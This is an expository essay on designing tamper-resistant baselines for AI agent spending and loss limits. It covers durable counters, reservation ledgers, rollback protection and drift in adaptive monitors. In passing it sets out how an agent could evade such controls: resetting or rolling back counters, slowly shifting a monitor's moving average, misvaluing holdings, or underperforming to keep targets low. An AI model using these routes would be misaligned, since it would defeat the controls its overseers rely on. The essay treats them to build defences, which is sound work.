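A timestamp can show that a record of the peak existed on 3 March, but the enforcer needs the current peak and spending total before every order. The stored peak should rise with each new high and never fall. The stored spending total should rise with each purchase and fall only as old purchases leave the time window. If the enforcer loses either number or accepts an old copy, the limit becomes looser even though nobody has changed the rule.

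### Forgotten peaks

The company's loss limit restricts drawdown, which is 1 − V/M, where V is the current value and M is the high-water mark. After each valuation, the enforcer replaces M with the larger of M and V.

Suppose an account goes from 100 to 120 and then down to 109. The floor is 108, so the agent can lose only 1 more before reaching it. If the harness restarts without a saved peak and takes the current value as the new peak, the floor drops to 98.1, which is 18.25% below the true peak.

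Repeated resets compound the allowed loss. If each reset comes just as the account reaches its floor, k resets lower the recorded peak to 0.9ᵏ of the true peak. The account can then fall another 10%, to 0.9ᵏ⁺¹ of the true peak. One reset allows a total loss of 19%, and six allow 52%.

Resets can hide a large loss even if nobody times them deliberately. If the harness restarts every morning and the account loses 2% a day, the harness never records a drawdown above 2%, even though the account has lost about 45% after 30 days.

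The enforcer can prevent resets by refusing any write that lowers M, but some reductions are legitimate. A single erroneously high price would raise the floor and stop the agent until somebody corrected the mark. The certifier, but not the agent, should be able to make that correction.

Deposits and withdrawals cause a similar problem. A withdrawal of $20,000 from an account at its $120,000 peak looks like a 17% loss, while a deposit can hide a real loss. Funds avoid this by tracking the value per unit. Suppose the company divides its account into 1,200 units, worth $100 each at the peak. When the account falls to $109,000, each unit is worth $90.83. A deposit of $11,000 buys about 121 new units at that price, and the drawdown stays at 9.2%. If the enforcer measured only the account's total value, the same deposit would reset the drawdown to zero.

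### Who values the account

Storing the peak correctly doesn't make a loss limit reliable if V is wrong. An agent under a loss limit benefits when today's V is too high, and it can most easily overstate the value of holdings that rarely trade.

Suppose the account peaks at $120,000, with $60,000 in listed shares and $60,000 in a private contract. Later the shares fall to $55,000 and the contract to $45,000. The true drawdown is 17%, so the agent should have stopped. But if the agent values the contract at $58,000, the drawdown appears to be 6%.

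Fund investors usually rely on two outside parties. A custodian holds the assets and can confirm what the fund owns. An administrator calculates what the fund is worth. A custodian would expose a contract that doesn't exist, but it may not value a real one. An administrator gives more protection if it gets its prices and contract terms from someone other than the fund's manager.

An outside valuation can fail when the person whose results it measures can change the inputs, as the case of the US investment firm Infinity Q shows. The firm used a third-party pricing service to value complex derivatives. In 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission charged the firm's founder with altering the inputs to that service and manipulating its code, and so overvaluing the funds' assets by more than $1 billion. He pleaded guilty to securities fraud later that year.

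The company in the running example would have the same problem if an outside valuer asked the agent for the terms of the private contract, so the valuer should get them from the other party. If no outsider can value a holding reliably, the company could count it as zero in both the peak and the current value used for the loss limit, and cap the holding's size separately.

### Spending first or reserving first

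A spending total is easier to verify than a valuation, but the order of purchasing and checking matters more. Many tools make a purchase, add its cost to the total, and stop the agent if the total has passed the cap. The last purchase can therefore push the total over the cap by almost its full price.

In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their budgets from public reports on 21 software projects. In one, a user of Claude Code spent $235 in four days. Khan chose the projects partly because they had such problems, so the collection shows that overruns recur but not how common they are.

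Khan also ran a task that keeps retrying, with spending capped at two cents. Five common arrangements each exceeded the cap in all 30 runs. Three limited only the number of steps, and two checked the cost after each call. A program that reserved the money before each call never exceeded the cap. The 30 runs were nearly identical, so they amount to little more than one observation per arrangement, but Khan also found no violations in 160 runs of the reserving program that varied more.

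Checking afterwards lets agents exceed a cap by much more when several spend at once. Suppose 20 sub-agents share a $10 cap and have already spent $9.50. Each reads the total, finds it below $10, and spends $1 before any of them records a purchase. The total reaches $29.50. If they had taken turns, the first would have brought it to $10.50 and the check would have stopped the other 19.

Including the next purchase in the check does not solve this. If each purchase costs 50 cents, every sub-agent calculates a new total of exactly $10 and goes ahead, and actual spending reaches $19.50.

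The remedy is to reserve money before spending it. Let s be settled spending, r the amount reserved for purchases in progress, c the most the next purchase could cost, and B the cap. The purchase may go ahead only if

s + r + c ≤ B

The enforcer then follows three steps:

1. Lock the ledger, check the rule, add c to r if the purchase fits, and unlock the ledger.
2. Make the purchase.
3. Lock the ledger again, remove c from r, add the actual cost to s, and unlock it.

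The check and the reservation have to happen under the same lock, so that the first sub-agent to acquire it reserves the last 50 cents and the enforcer refuses the other 19 sub-agents.

Khan tested this race with three sub-agents and a cap of 60 units, where a unit is a thousandth of a cent. Each call cost 23 units, but the program estimated 31 in advance. Without a lock, the three calls cost 69 units and exceeded the cap in all 30 trials. With a lock and a reservation, no trial exceeded it. But only one call went ahead in each trial, because two reservations of 31 units would exceed the cap, even though two calls would have actually cost only 46.

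Reservation therefore leaves part of the budget unused for a while. Khan's default method reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average, with a median of 2.5. Counting tokens (the units of text that providers bill) more exactly reduced this to between 1.0 and 1.1 times, but added about one to two seconds to each call. For some models, providers also charge for hidden reasoning that the usual output limit doesn't cover, so even a careful reservation can be too small. Supplies are simpler, because the enforcer can reserve exactly the price the seller quotes.

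A reservation also needs a rule for unclear outcomes, such as a connection that drops just after the agent has sent a payment. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, releases the reservation only if it is certain that the operation never started. If the operation may have gone through and no better measurement exists, the system charges the full reserved amount. This can overstate spending until somebody checks with the bank, but releasing the reservation would let the agent spend the same allowance again whenever a payment went through and the reply was lost.

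*Insuring Every Action* (Hao-Hsuan Chen, 2026) describes a similar system for refunds, payments and database changes. The system reserves an amount and issues a permit that includes the ledger's current sequence number. If that number or the relevant data have changed by the time the agent uses the permit, the system rejects the permit and has to price the action again. It also treats a refund split into five smaller ones as a single exposure, so the agent does not get a separate budget for each.

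### Refunds and negative amounts

A total that should only rise also has to reject negative entries. *Concordat* (2026), a system for coordinating agents, lets one agent give part of its budget to another and deducts that amount from the giver's budget. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its own budget this way. An agent with $70 left could have given a sub-agent −$100 and ended up with $170. The next version fixed this.

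Genuine refunds do reduce net spending. The enforcer can allow for them without ever lowering a stored number by keeping one total for purchases, P, and another for refunds, F. Both only rise, and the baseline is

b = P − F

Different parties can then certify the two totals. The harness may add to P, because the agent gains nothing from overstating its purchases, but only the bank's record of money received should add to F.

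### Counters that start again

A budget can lose its running total much as a system can lose a recorded peak. Docker's *Budget*, the documentation for spending limits in the company's agent software, describes caps on money, tokens and working time. The counters are kept in memory and run across all the messages in a session, but they start from zero in a new session. They also start from zero when the server restarts, even if the agent resumes a stored conversation along with its record of past costs.

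Docker calls the budget a per-session ceiling, "not a lifetime quota across sessions." That is a reasonable way to stop one job from overspending, but it does not enforce the company's limit of $500 in 24 hours. With a cap of $50 per session, anyone who can start sessions, including an agent with command-line access, can spend another $50 by starting a new one.

The same documentation lists other gaps. The software checks limits between turns, so a run can exceed its cap by whatever the turn in progress uses. A model without a known price adds nothing to the money total, although the software warns the user. Agents that run in an external harness skip the budget check.

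AWS recommends separate budgets for each cycle of an agent's loop, each task and each day. A counter in memory can track the first two, but the daily total has to last beyond the session, so it needs storage that a restart does not clear.

Budgets can also start again under a new name. Redpanda's *Set Up Budgets* explains that if an agent is deleted and another is created with the same name, the new one continues the old budget. This prevents the simplest way of resetting a budget. An agent that could create others under new names might still get a new budget, so the company should attach the budget to the bank account or department that pays.

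In tests by Li and colleagues, a sub-agent could write outside its workspace exactly when its parent could, in all 45 runs. A sub-agent that inherits a copy of its parent's permissions has the same access as its parent, but copying a budget increases the total the agents can spend. If 20 sub-agents each inherit a copy of the remaining $70, they can spend $1,400 between them.

Microsoft found this fault in an early version of TokenOps, its system for controlling the cost of agents. A research agent and a summarising agent ran in separate processes under one $2 cap, but each process kept its own counter, so together they could spend $4 and still pass every local check. Microsoft moved the count into one shared ledger. By default, though, TokenOps reads a local copy of that ledger, to avoid a network trip each time, and updates the shared one just after each call. In this mode, agents that spend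 at the same moment could presumably still exceed the cap. TokenOps also has a strict setting, which is slower but safer.

Docker makes all agents with the same named budget share a single allowance, which avoids the copying problem within a session. *Agent libOS* instead charges each cost to the agent that incurred it and to every agent above it.

Automatic refills can undo a working budget. If a prepaid account adds $500 whenever its balance drops below $50, the balance no longer limits total spending. Fireblocks' *x402 agent spending controls* recommends keeping the balance small, refilling it on a schedule, and separately capping the rate of spending. Each refill should bring the balance up to a fixed amount, because adding a fixed amount each time lets unused money accumulate and increases the worst possible loss.

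Some widely used agents may have no such quota to protect. Li and colleagues found no token budget in the coding agents they surveyed, and no limit on how many levels of sub-agents an agent can create. They relied mostly on documentation, so they may have missed budgets or limits that exist. Docker's agent was not in the survey.

### Old records with valid signatures

Saving the totals to disk solves the restart problem but makes rollback possible, because last week's file still has a valid signature.

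*ROTE* (Matetic, 2017) gives the example of a program that guards a bank balance of 300. It sends 100 to one user and 200 to another. An attacker then restarts the program with an older saved state, and it sends another 100 that it no longer has. The program runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that even the machine's administrator can't read or alter. Chockler and Gotsman explain that this protection covers only a running program. Once the power is off, someone can replace the saved state with an older version without detection.

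Ordinary use can cause a rollback, without an attacker. Many agent products let users return to an earlier checkpoint when a task goes wrong, but this doesn't undo the agent's spending. Suppose an agent has a $500 budget, and the checkpoint includes a spending total of $100. If the agent has spent another $330 since then, restoring the checkpoint makes $400 appear available when only $70 is left. *Agent libOS* keeps its records of outside effects when it restores a checkpoint, and any spending ledger should do the same.

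The general remedy is a version number. The enforcer assigns one to each saved state and increases it with every change. A separate counter, which can only go up, stores the latest number. If the file has version 41 when the counter shows 57, the file is old and the enforcer will not run. This leaves open where to keep the counter.

### Hardware counters

Some chips contain a monotonic counter, which software can increase but never decrease. *CRISP* (Hartono, Brito and Fetzer, 2024) compares several of these counters with ROTE, which spreads the counter over several machines. The last column below is calculated from the paper's figures.

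| Counter | Time per write | Writes before it wears out | Life at one write per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX (a trusted execution environment) | 80–250 ms | 1.05 million | 12 days |
| TPM (a security chip in many computers) | About 25 ms | 300,000 to 1.4 million | 3 to 16 days |
| eMMC storage chip | About 20 ms | 4.3 billion | 136 years |
| Four ROTE servers | 1–3 ms | No limit | No limit |

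Other measurements show that these chips are slow. *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) gives about 10 increments per second for TPM counters. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) measured an average of 60 milliseconds for an SGX counter, which limited a test service to about 12 operations per second.

How soon a TPM counter wears out depends on what the enforcer counts. Counting one agent's purchases, at a dozen a day, would take at least 68 years to wear it out, but counting every call by a large team of agents could do so within days.

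Hartono and colleagues reduce the number of writes by combining many updates into one counter increment. Until that increment happens, an attacker can still roll back the updates in the batch. Their system lets a program wait for the increment, so an enforcer could batch small model calls without waiting but wait before it releases a large payment.

If the machine crashes after saving the new state but before increasing the counter, their numbers don't match and the program will not restart. Increasing the counter first does not help, because a crash before the state is saved leaves an old state that looks like a rollback. In either case, someone has to establish the correct total from other records before the agent can work again.

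### Counters held by other machines or parties

Several machines can keep copies of the counter, so that resetting one does not roll back the count. *ROTE* takes this approach, and an attacker can defeat it only by resetting every participating machine to its initial state. These counters are fast and do not wear out, but they make the enforcer depend on a network. In *Nimble*, Angel, Basu and colleagues describe a replicated ledger that lets a program check whether its stored data are the latest version, and that keeps working if a minority of its copies fail.

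Nimble requires programmers to adapt their software to it. *Rollbaccine* (2025) avoids this by copying the program's disk writes to other machines. It reduced speed by at most 19% on most of the tested workloads, but a workload that constantly forces data onto the disk had a 71% throughput overhead and delays 2.7 times as long. A spending ledger also has to force each entry onto the disk before the payment goes out, so its slowdown may be closer to that of the second case, though the agent in the running example makes too few purchases for the slowdown to be noticeable.

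Copies protect against the agent only if it can't restart them all. If the company runs four servers under one cloud account and the agent has its password, the four provide little more protection than one.

The company could instead have an outside auditor hold the version number. After each change, the enforcer would send the auditor the new number and a hash of the state. After a restart, it would request the latest pair, with a nonce to rule out an old reply. This takes one exchange over the network and causes no wear, but the agent can't start while the auditor is unreachable. The bank already keeps such a record of spending, and the broker's daily statements may be enough to reconstruct the peak.

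### When the counter is lost

A hardware counter is tied to one machine, so when a program moves, the counter on the new machine starts at zero. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) carries the old value over as an offset and adds it to the new counter. If the old counter stood at 57, the new one starts with an effective value of 57. The offset needs the same protection as the counter it replaces, since anyone who can set it to 41 can make a version 41 file look current.

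If the old value is gone, the operator may be tempted to delete the saved state and start again. Hartono and colleagues' system allows this and creates a new counter for the new state. The software then runs normally, but it has lost its record of the peak and the day's spending. So anyone with permission to delete the state and start again can also reset the baseline.

A safer rule is to assume the worst until the certifier has rebuilt the number. For the spending limit, the enforcer would treat the whole $500 as spent. For the loss limit, it would halt the agent's trading until the broker supplied the account's past values. The company loses some working time, but this is usually less harmful than letting the agent continue from a false baseline.

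### When a fixed cap is the better choice

A fixed floor of $108,000 would avoid much of this work. The enforcer wouldn't have to store a peak, which a restart could erase. The company could ask the broker to enforce the floor, though the enforcer would still need a reliable value for V.

The fixed floor is probably the better choice for a short job, for an account whose value changes little, or when nobody independent can record the peak. But if the account grows to $200,000, the same floor allows a loss of 46% unless somebody remembers to raise it.

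A fixed spending cap, such as "at most $500 in total", still requires a running total, which can restart or roll back. A prepaid card with $500 on it works better because the card issuer keeps the balance and declines any payment above it. A daily limit enforced by the bank would have the same main advantage, because the bank would control the number.

For the investment account, the company can keep the 10% drawdown limit and add a fixed floor of, say, $90,000. If the harness loses its record of the peak, the agent may lose more money than it should, but it still has to stop at $90,000, however many resets follow. A manager could review the broker's statements every three months and raise the floor if the account has grown.

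## Baselines that shift with the agent's own behaviour

When a manager resets a floor every three months, the agent's trading during those months helps determine the new floor, even if the broker's statements are accurate and their signatures valid. The same applies to any baseline computed from the agent's past conduct.

Suppose the company adds a rule that alerts a manager when the agent's purchases for the day exceed its recent average by more than $50. An agent that averages $200 a day can spend $245 without an alert, which slightly raises the average. This baseline shifting can also happen without intent, if the agent's work gradually becomes more expensive. A high-water mark is less vulnerable because new highs can only tighten the loss limit.

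### Impact penalties

Much of the work on this problem began with attempts to train agents that do their task without needless damage. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at every step:

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the reward for taking action a in state s, s′ is a baseline state of the world, d measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and β sets the weight of the penalty. They compared three baselines:

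- Starting state: the world as it was when the agent began.
- Inaction: the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted.
- Stepwise inaction: the world as it would be now if the agent had left out only its latest action.

Krakovna and colleagues tested these baselines in small simulated worlds, two of which contain a conveyor belt. In one, the belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, who eats it. The agent only has to reach a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it touches the dish. With the starting-state baseline, eaten sushi counts as a change to the world, so the agent takes the dish off the belt to prevent it. This behaviour, which they call interference, occurred with two of their three ways of measuring deviation. The third avoided it only because its penalty was at the maximum whatever the agent did.

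In the other world, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns its reward by taking the vase off. If the agent had never acted, the vase would be broken, so the inaction baseline counts an intact vase as a deviation for the rest of the run. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, which is called offsetting. Offsetting did not occur with penalties that counted only irreversible losses, because taking a vase off a belt is reversible.

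The stepwise baseline removes the reason for offsetting, because the agent is penalized for each change only once, when it makes it, and the new state then becomes part of the baseline. Every version of the penalty with this baseline passed both belt tests. To cover delayed effects, the method also simulates what would happen next if the agent did nothing more, so putting a vase on the belt counts as breaking the vase.

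The drawback is that each comparison covers only the latest action. Penalties for many small changes still add up in the agent's total reward, but a limit applied to each step separately does not restrict their total. A rule that no single trade may lose more than 1% of the account permits 50 trades that together lose 39%. This follows from the definition of the stepwise baseline and is not one of the experimental results.

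A later paper, *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021), points out that doing nothing is not always safe. If an agent driving on a highway stops acting, the car will probably crash, so a baseline of inaction includes a crash. Offsetting, where an agent counteracts the effects of its own earlier actions, is also sometimes desirable. An agent that goes out shopping should close the front door behind it, because the wind might knock over a vase. The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for the possible damage to the vase when it opens the door, but gives it no credit for closing the door. Lindner and colleagues concluded that the field needed a new baseline.

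*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) suggests a compromise that compares the agent's plan with inaction over a limited period. The agent then has a reason to undo a recent disturbance, but not one from long ago that other people have since built on. The agent can still cause harm that appears only after the period ends.

Monitoring deployed agents involves close counterparts of the three baselines. A frozen reference score is a starting-state baseline. A control group, like the inaction baseline, estimates what would have happened without the agent. A moving average continually includes the agent's most recent behaviour, so it shares the weakness of the stepwise baseline.

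### How far an average can move

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) studies detectors that flag a reading if it lies more than a fixed tolerance from the average of earlier readings. Readings that pass enter the average, so somebody can shift it without setting off an alarm. The paper calculates how far the average can move if every new reading lies as far to one side as the tolerance allows.

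Let n be the number of readings in the original average, i the number of new readings, and D the shift, measured in tolerances. For n = 1,000, the results are:

| How the detector computes its average | Shift after i new readings | Readings needed to shift it by one tolerance | By three tolerances |
|---|---|---|---|
| It keeps every reading | At most ln(1 + i/n) | At least 1,719 | At least 19,086 |
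| Each new reading has weight 1/n | i/n | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| As above, but only 10% of readings come from the party shifting it | At most 0.11 on average | Not reached on average | Not reached on average |

Keeping every reading in the average gives good protection because each new one counts for less as the history grows. But the average also responds very slowly to legitimate changes, which is why people use moving averages.

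The i/n result is exact for an average that gives each new reading a fixed weight, and it holds on average for a window that drops a random old reading. An ordinary moving average can move faster because it drops the oldest readings first, and those predate the shift. If the dropped readings equal the original average, the shift after n new readings is (1 + 1/n)ⁿ − 1, or about 1.72 tolerances for n = 1,000.

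In the spending example, suppose the agent spends exactly $50 above its average every day for 30 days. Without triggering an alert, a fixed-weight average with n = 30 rises from $200 to $250, and an ordinary 30-day average rises to about $284.

The last row of the table follows from a simple balance. Let ν be the share of readings that come from the party shifting the average, and suppose that the other readings still centre on the original average, where D = 0. Each of the shifting party's readings lies one tolerance above the current average and raises it by 1/n. Each of the others lies D below it on average and lowers it by D/n. The expected change per reading is therefore

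[ν − (1 − ν)D] / n

The average stops moving when this is zero, which gives

D = ν / (1 − ν)

With ν = 10%, the ceiling is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11 tolerances. The expected shift is 0.066 tolerances after 1,000 readings in total and approaches this ceiling after several thousand. With ν = 50%, the ceiling is one tolerance.

When a monitor compares an agent only with its own past, the agent supplies every reading, so ν is 1 and the formula gives no ceiling. Pooling the records of ten agents would reduce each one's share to 10%, but only if the other nine behave independently. Ten copies of one model may drift together, and in Vaid's experiments, agents copied one another's cheating.

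The derivation also assumes that the detector accepts all the honest readings. As the average moves, the detector may start to reject some of them, which increases the other party's share. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a second defence: if the rate of false alarms exceeds a set level α, the detector stops learning and returns to an earlier safe state. The ceiling then becomes

[ν + α(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − α)]

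With ν = 10% and α = 0.5%, this is about 0.117, only slightly higher than before. On recorded web traffic, they calculated that 20 types of attack would need between about 5% and 15% of all traffic to succeed. For one type the predicted share was 15.2%, and in simulation the attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. The theory is therefore a good guide when an operator knows what share of the data each source supplies.

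### Monitors that learn what is normal

Some monitors of AI agents use baselines of this kind. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors that summarise an agent's recent behaviour, compare the summary with an adaptive baseline, and flag large differences. It calls the approach promising and cites a design from *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (Shukla, 2025).

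Shukla's monitor computes scores for capability, robustness, safety, human factors and cost. Each score S has a baseline θ that follows it:

θₜ = 0.25 Sₜ + 0.75 θₜ₋₁

The monitor raises an alert when the score S differs from θ by more than a set multiple of the score's recent standard deviation. Another test checks for unusual combinations of scores. In simulations, the system detected agents drifting from their goals after 5.6 seconds on average, compared with 12.3 seconds for fixed thresholds, and its false alarm rate was 0.9% compared with 4.5%.

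These are good results for injected faults, but they don't show how the monitor would handle an agent that keeps each change within the threshold. Each new score closes a quarter of the gap, so the formula for a fixed weight applies with n = 4. If the tolerance stays the same, θ can therefore move by a full tolerance in three readings when the monitor updates θ before the check, or four when it updates θ afterwards.

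Another problem is that the monitor can detect the start of a steady drift but can't show how far it has gone. Before computing the scores, the monitor rescales each measurement by subtracting its recent mean and dividing by its recent standard deviation, over a window of 80 readings. Suppose a cost rises by the same amount at every reading and varies little otherwise. If it rises twice as fast, its distance from the mean and its standard deviation both double, so the rescaled value stays the same. Direct calculation gives a value of about 1.71 at any speed. θ then reaches that value, and the gap disappears.

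Security monitoring has a similar weakness. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) notes that statistical baselines may lose sensitivity when odd behaviour lasts long enough to become normal. However, adaptive detectors do not always fail in this way. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) found that a periodically retrained detector for industrial equipment resisted all ten relevant attacks in a standard dataset.

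Freezing the baseline stops it from following the agent, but slow drift can still go undetected. Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, gradually corrupted the sensor readings of simulated robots. Detectors compared each robot's prediction errors with errors recorded before the corruption began. They almost never detected drift below a narrow range of rates, treating it as normal variation, and almost always detected drift above that range. They never detected drift that rose and fell in a regular wave, even at the largest size tested. One fragile robot often fell over before any detector raised an alarm.

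Hong's robots received false observations and did not change their own conduct on purpose, and each drift lasted at most 700 steps, so the exact thresholds are of little use for a spending monitor. The result is still a reason to add up deviations from a frozen baseline instead of judging each one separately. An agent that overspends by $10 a day stays well below the $50 threshold, but its excess adds up to $300 after 30 days.

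### Reference models that developers replace

Developers use a moving baseline for a different purpose when they train language models. To keep reward training from changing a model too much, they subtract a penalty from the reward based on the model's distance from a reference model. The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence, which is zero when both models give every output the same probability and grows as the probabilities differ more.

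The reference is usually a fixed model, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that it can be an earlier checkpoint from the same training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes periodically replacing it with a recent copy of the model, because otherwise the penalty comes to dominate and training slows. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also refreshes the reference at regular intervals, to allow progress without a single large drift.

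The effect on the original limit has a simple form. With reward R and penalty weight β, the best model under the penalty gives each output y a probability proportional to

π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

where π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability for y. If this model becomes the new reference and training reaches its optimum again, the exponent becomes 2R(y)/β. After i rounds it is iR(y)/β, which is what a single round would produce with the original reference and a penalty weight of β/i. Ten rounds therefore weaken the hold of the original reference to a tenth of its stated strength, while each round applies the full penalty.

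*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses this equivalence to compare two training methods. One replaced the reference after each round, and the other kept the first reference and reduced the penalty weight to β/i. Replacing the reference worked better. The paper's suggested explanation is that replacement keeps the model close to outputs for which the reward was found reliable in the previous round, which a weaker penalty does not guarantee.

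So replacing the reference can be a sensible way to train. It also differs from the spending example because the training schedule, not the model, determines when the baseline moves. But small penalties in every round are poor evidence that the final model is still close to the first one, because the total KL divergence can exceed the sum of the divergences between rounds. For two bell curves of the same width, the divergence grows with the square of the distance between their centres, so ten equal steps in one direction produce 100 times the divergence of one step. A developer who wants to limit total change also has to keep the first reference and measure the distance from it.

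### Targets based on past results

In the examples so far, an agent gains by pulling the baseline towards what it wants to do. When good results lead to a stricter target, an agent may instead gain by doing worse than it could. Economists call this the ratchet effect. A classic example is the Soviet factory manager who held back output because planners would raise the next year's quota after a good year.

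Suppose the company sets the agent's monthly error target at the agent's average over the previous three months and gives it one point for each error below the target. Avoiding one more error this month earns the agent one point, but it also lowers each of the next three targets by a third of an error. The agent loses one point in total over those three months, so it gains nothing overall from the improvement.

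If the agent values later points slightly less, it keeps a small part of the gain. Suppose that each month the target moves a share λ of the way towards the latest result, and that the agent discounts later points at a rate r per month. Of each point earned by an improvement, the agent then keeps

r / (r + λ)

With r = 1% and λ = 1/3, it keeps about 3%. The calculation shows an incentive, not what any particular agent will do. An agent trained only on immediate results would have no reason to consider next month's target.

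People and companies respond to such incentives, as a US electricity case shows. Grid operators pay some large customers to use less power at certain times. Nobody can measure how much a customer would have used otherwise, so the operator estimates it from the customer's earlier consumption and pays for the difference between that estimate and actual use.

Rumford Paper Company, which ran a mill in Maine with its own generator, joined a programme of this kind in New England in 2007. According to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the mill ran its generator less than usual during the days that set its baseline and bought more power from the grid. It then returned to normal operation and received payments for reductions it had not made. In a 2013 settlement, Rumford agreed to pay a $10 million penalty and return about $2.8 million. That year, FERC also ordered another Maine mill,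 Lincoln Paper and Tissue, to pay a $5 million penalty and return about $379,000 for similar conduct.

This could work even when the electricity meters were accurate. When the programme updated a customer's baseline, it also excluded days on which it had accepted that customer's offer. It accepted reductions offered at the minimum price almost every day, so an inflated baseline could last for months. Freezing a baseline therefore helps only if the original measurement was sound.

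### Freezing the baseline and replacing it safely

The company can reduce this risk by choosing a past period when the agent had no reason to expect that its behaviour would count towards a baseline. For the spending alert, the manager could fix the baseline at the average for the three months before anyone proposed the rule.

A frozen baseline eventually goes out of date as prices rise and the work changes, and the alert then goes off either every day or never. *Nautilus Compass* (2026), a monitor that compares users' requests with a fixed set of examples, has this problem because real requests gradually move away from the examples. It lets users' feedback change the set, but first tests the original and proposed sets on the same evaluation.

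Declared software updates are an unreliable guide to when a baseline needs measuring again. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) tracked the rate of critical failures in an evaluation programme. Weekly changes in that rate had a standard deviation of 0.93 percentage points, and 0.76 points remained after accounting for everything in the change log. The paper does not attribute all of the remaining variation to the agent. Richard and colleagues recommend giving test evidence an expiry condition, so that it has to be renewed even if nobody has announced a change.

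Replacing a baseline brings back the problem of small declines adding up, because each new baseline may be slightly worse than the last. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) gives a way to limit the total decline for agents that propose changes to their own prompts, memory or tools. The method compares every proposed version with a fixed reference version and allows a small decline, ε, on each protected ability. Before a new reference replaces the old one, it has to pass a "bridge test", which compares the two directly and allows a decline of at most ρ.

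If Q(A₀) is the first reference's score and Q(A) is the score of a version adopted after K replacements, adding up the permitted declines gives

Q(A) ≥ Q(A₀) − (ε + ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ_K)

For example, with 12 replacements, a tolerance of one point for each and a final tolerance of two points, the agent can end up at most 14 points below the first reference. The company knows this figure in advance, so if it is unacceptable, the company can reduce the tolerances or the number of replacements. This limit is valid only if every test uses the same measure and the same kind of task. It holds with a stated probability because each comparison relies on samples.

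Those samples can be very large. Lonkar's method also checks the automatic scorer against a more trusted one, in case it rates the new version too highly. Suppose there are two measures, the overall error rate is 5%, and the true result is 0.05 better than the threshold on a scale from 0 to 1. If that margin is divided equally between the two sources of uncertainty, Lonkar's planning formulas give about 62,000 test cases and 250,000 calibration cases per measure for the first candidate. Smaller samples might also be enough, but a company with a few thousand invoices couldn't use the method in this form.

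In simulations where the scorer was biased by 0.25 in favour of new versions, the method without calibration accepted a harmful version in 2,997 of 3,000 campaigns, while the calibrated method did so in none. At 5,000 cases of each type, however, the calibrated method accepted only 53% to 76% of the beneficial versions. Nobody has yet shown how it performs on real agents.

### Control groups

A control group measures what happens over the same period without the agent's influence. A baseline taken from that group can change as the work changes without being affected by the agent's conduct.

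*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) shows how well correcting for a shifting baseline can work. It analysed votes by people who compared answers from pairs of language models and could vote that both were bad. The models were frozen, so they couldn't have become worse. Yet the share of "both bad" votes rose significantly for 17 of the 18 models. The average rise across all 18 was 1.40 percentage points a month. After the researchers subtracted the monthly changes seen in pairs that did not include each model, the average trend fell to 0.19 points a month, although three models still had a significant upward trend.

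A company that compares its agent's current ratings with last year's could conclude that the agent has become worse when in fact its raters have become stricter. Rating a frozen older version in the same month as the current one would remove most of that error.

The same idea works for an automatic judge. *Who Drifted* (2026) uses a fixed set of human-labelled examples that is separate from the agent's work. A change in the agent can't affect the judge's scores on these examples, so if the scores move, the judge has changed and the company should not blame the agent.

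A control group works only if the agent can't influence it. Assigning invoices at random stops the agent from sending staff the hardest ones. A control group that shares a market with the agent is harder to protect, because the agent's purchases may change the prices everyone pays. The groups also have to be large enough, and someone has to keep paying staff to process invoices the agent could handle.

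### Random measurement periods

If the agent knows which days will set its baseline, it can shift the baseline by changing its behaviour on those days alone. The company can instead pick the days at random afterwards, which applies the idea behind decoupled approval to the choice of days.

Suppose the company bases the average on five days out of 90. If the agent knows which five, spending an extra $100 on one of them raises the average by $20. If the company picks the days at random after the period ends, each day has a 5 in 90 chance of selection, so the same extra spending raises the average by only about $1.11 in expectation. The agent would then have to spend 18 times as much extra to raise the baseline by the same expected amount.

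This is a good defence when unusual behaviour is expensive, as it is for a mill that buys power it does not need, but a weaker one when the agent loses little by it. An agent that can work slowly every day without consequences will do so on whichever days are chosen. Five-day averages also vary a good deal by chance, so the company might draw more days and accept a smaller deterrent.

### Payments that reward the truth

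Another approach removes the gain from a false baseline. In the electricity example, the customer could first buy its baseline quantity b at price p, and then sell back whatever it does not use at the same price. If it uses m, its total cost is

p·b − p(b − m) = p·m

If the customer buys its baseline at the same price the operator pays for reductions, the baseline cancels out and the customer gains nothing by inflating it. If the operator pays more than the customer paid, inflating the baseline becomes profitable. A customer that buys at 10 cents and sells back at 30 cents gains 20 cents for every unit of false baseline.

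A company can also ask for a forecast and reward its accuracy. Soviet planners tried a bonus formula of this kind in the 1970s. Let f be the forecast and y the actual output. The reward is

βf + α(y − f) if y ≥ f
βf − γ(f − y) if y < f

with α < β < γ. As long as the forecast is below the output, raising it by one unit changes the reward by β − α, which is a gain. Once the forecast exceeds the output, raising it further changes the reward by β − γ, which is a loss. The best forecast is therefore the true one.

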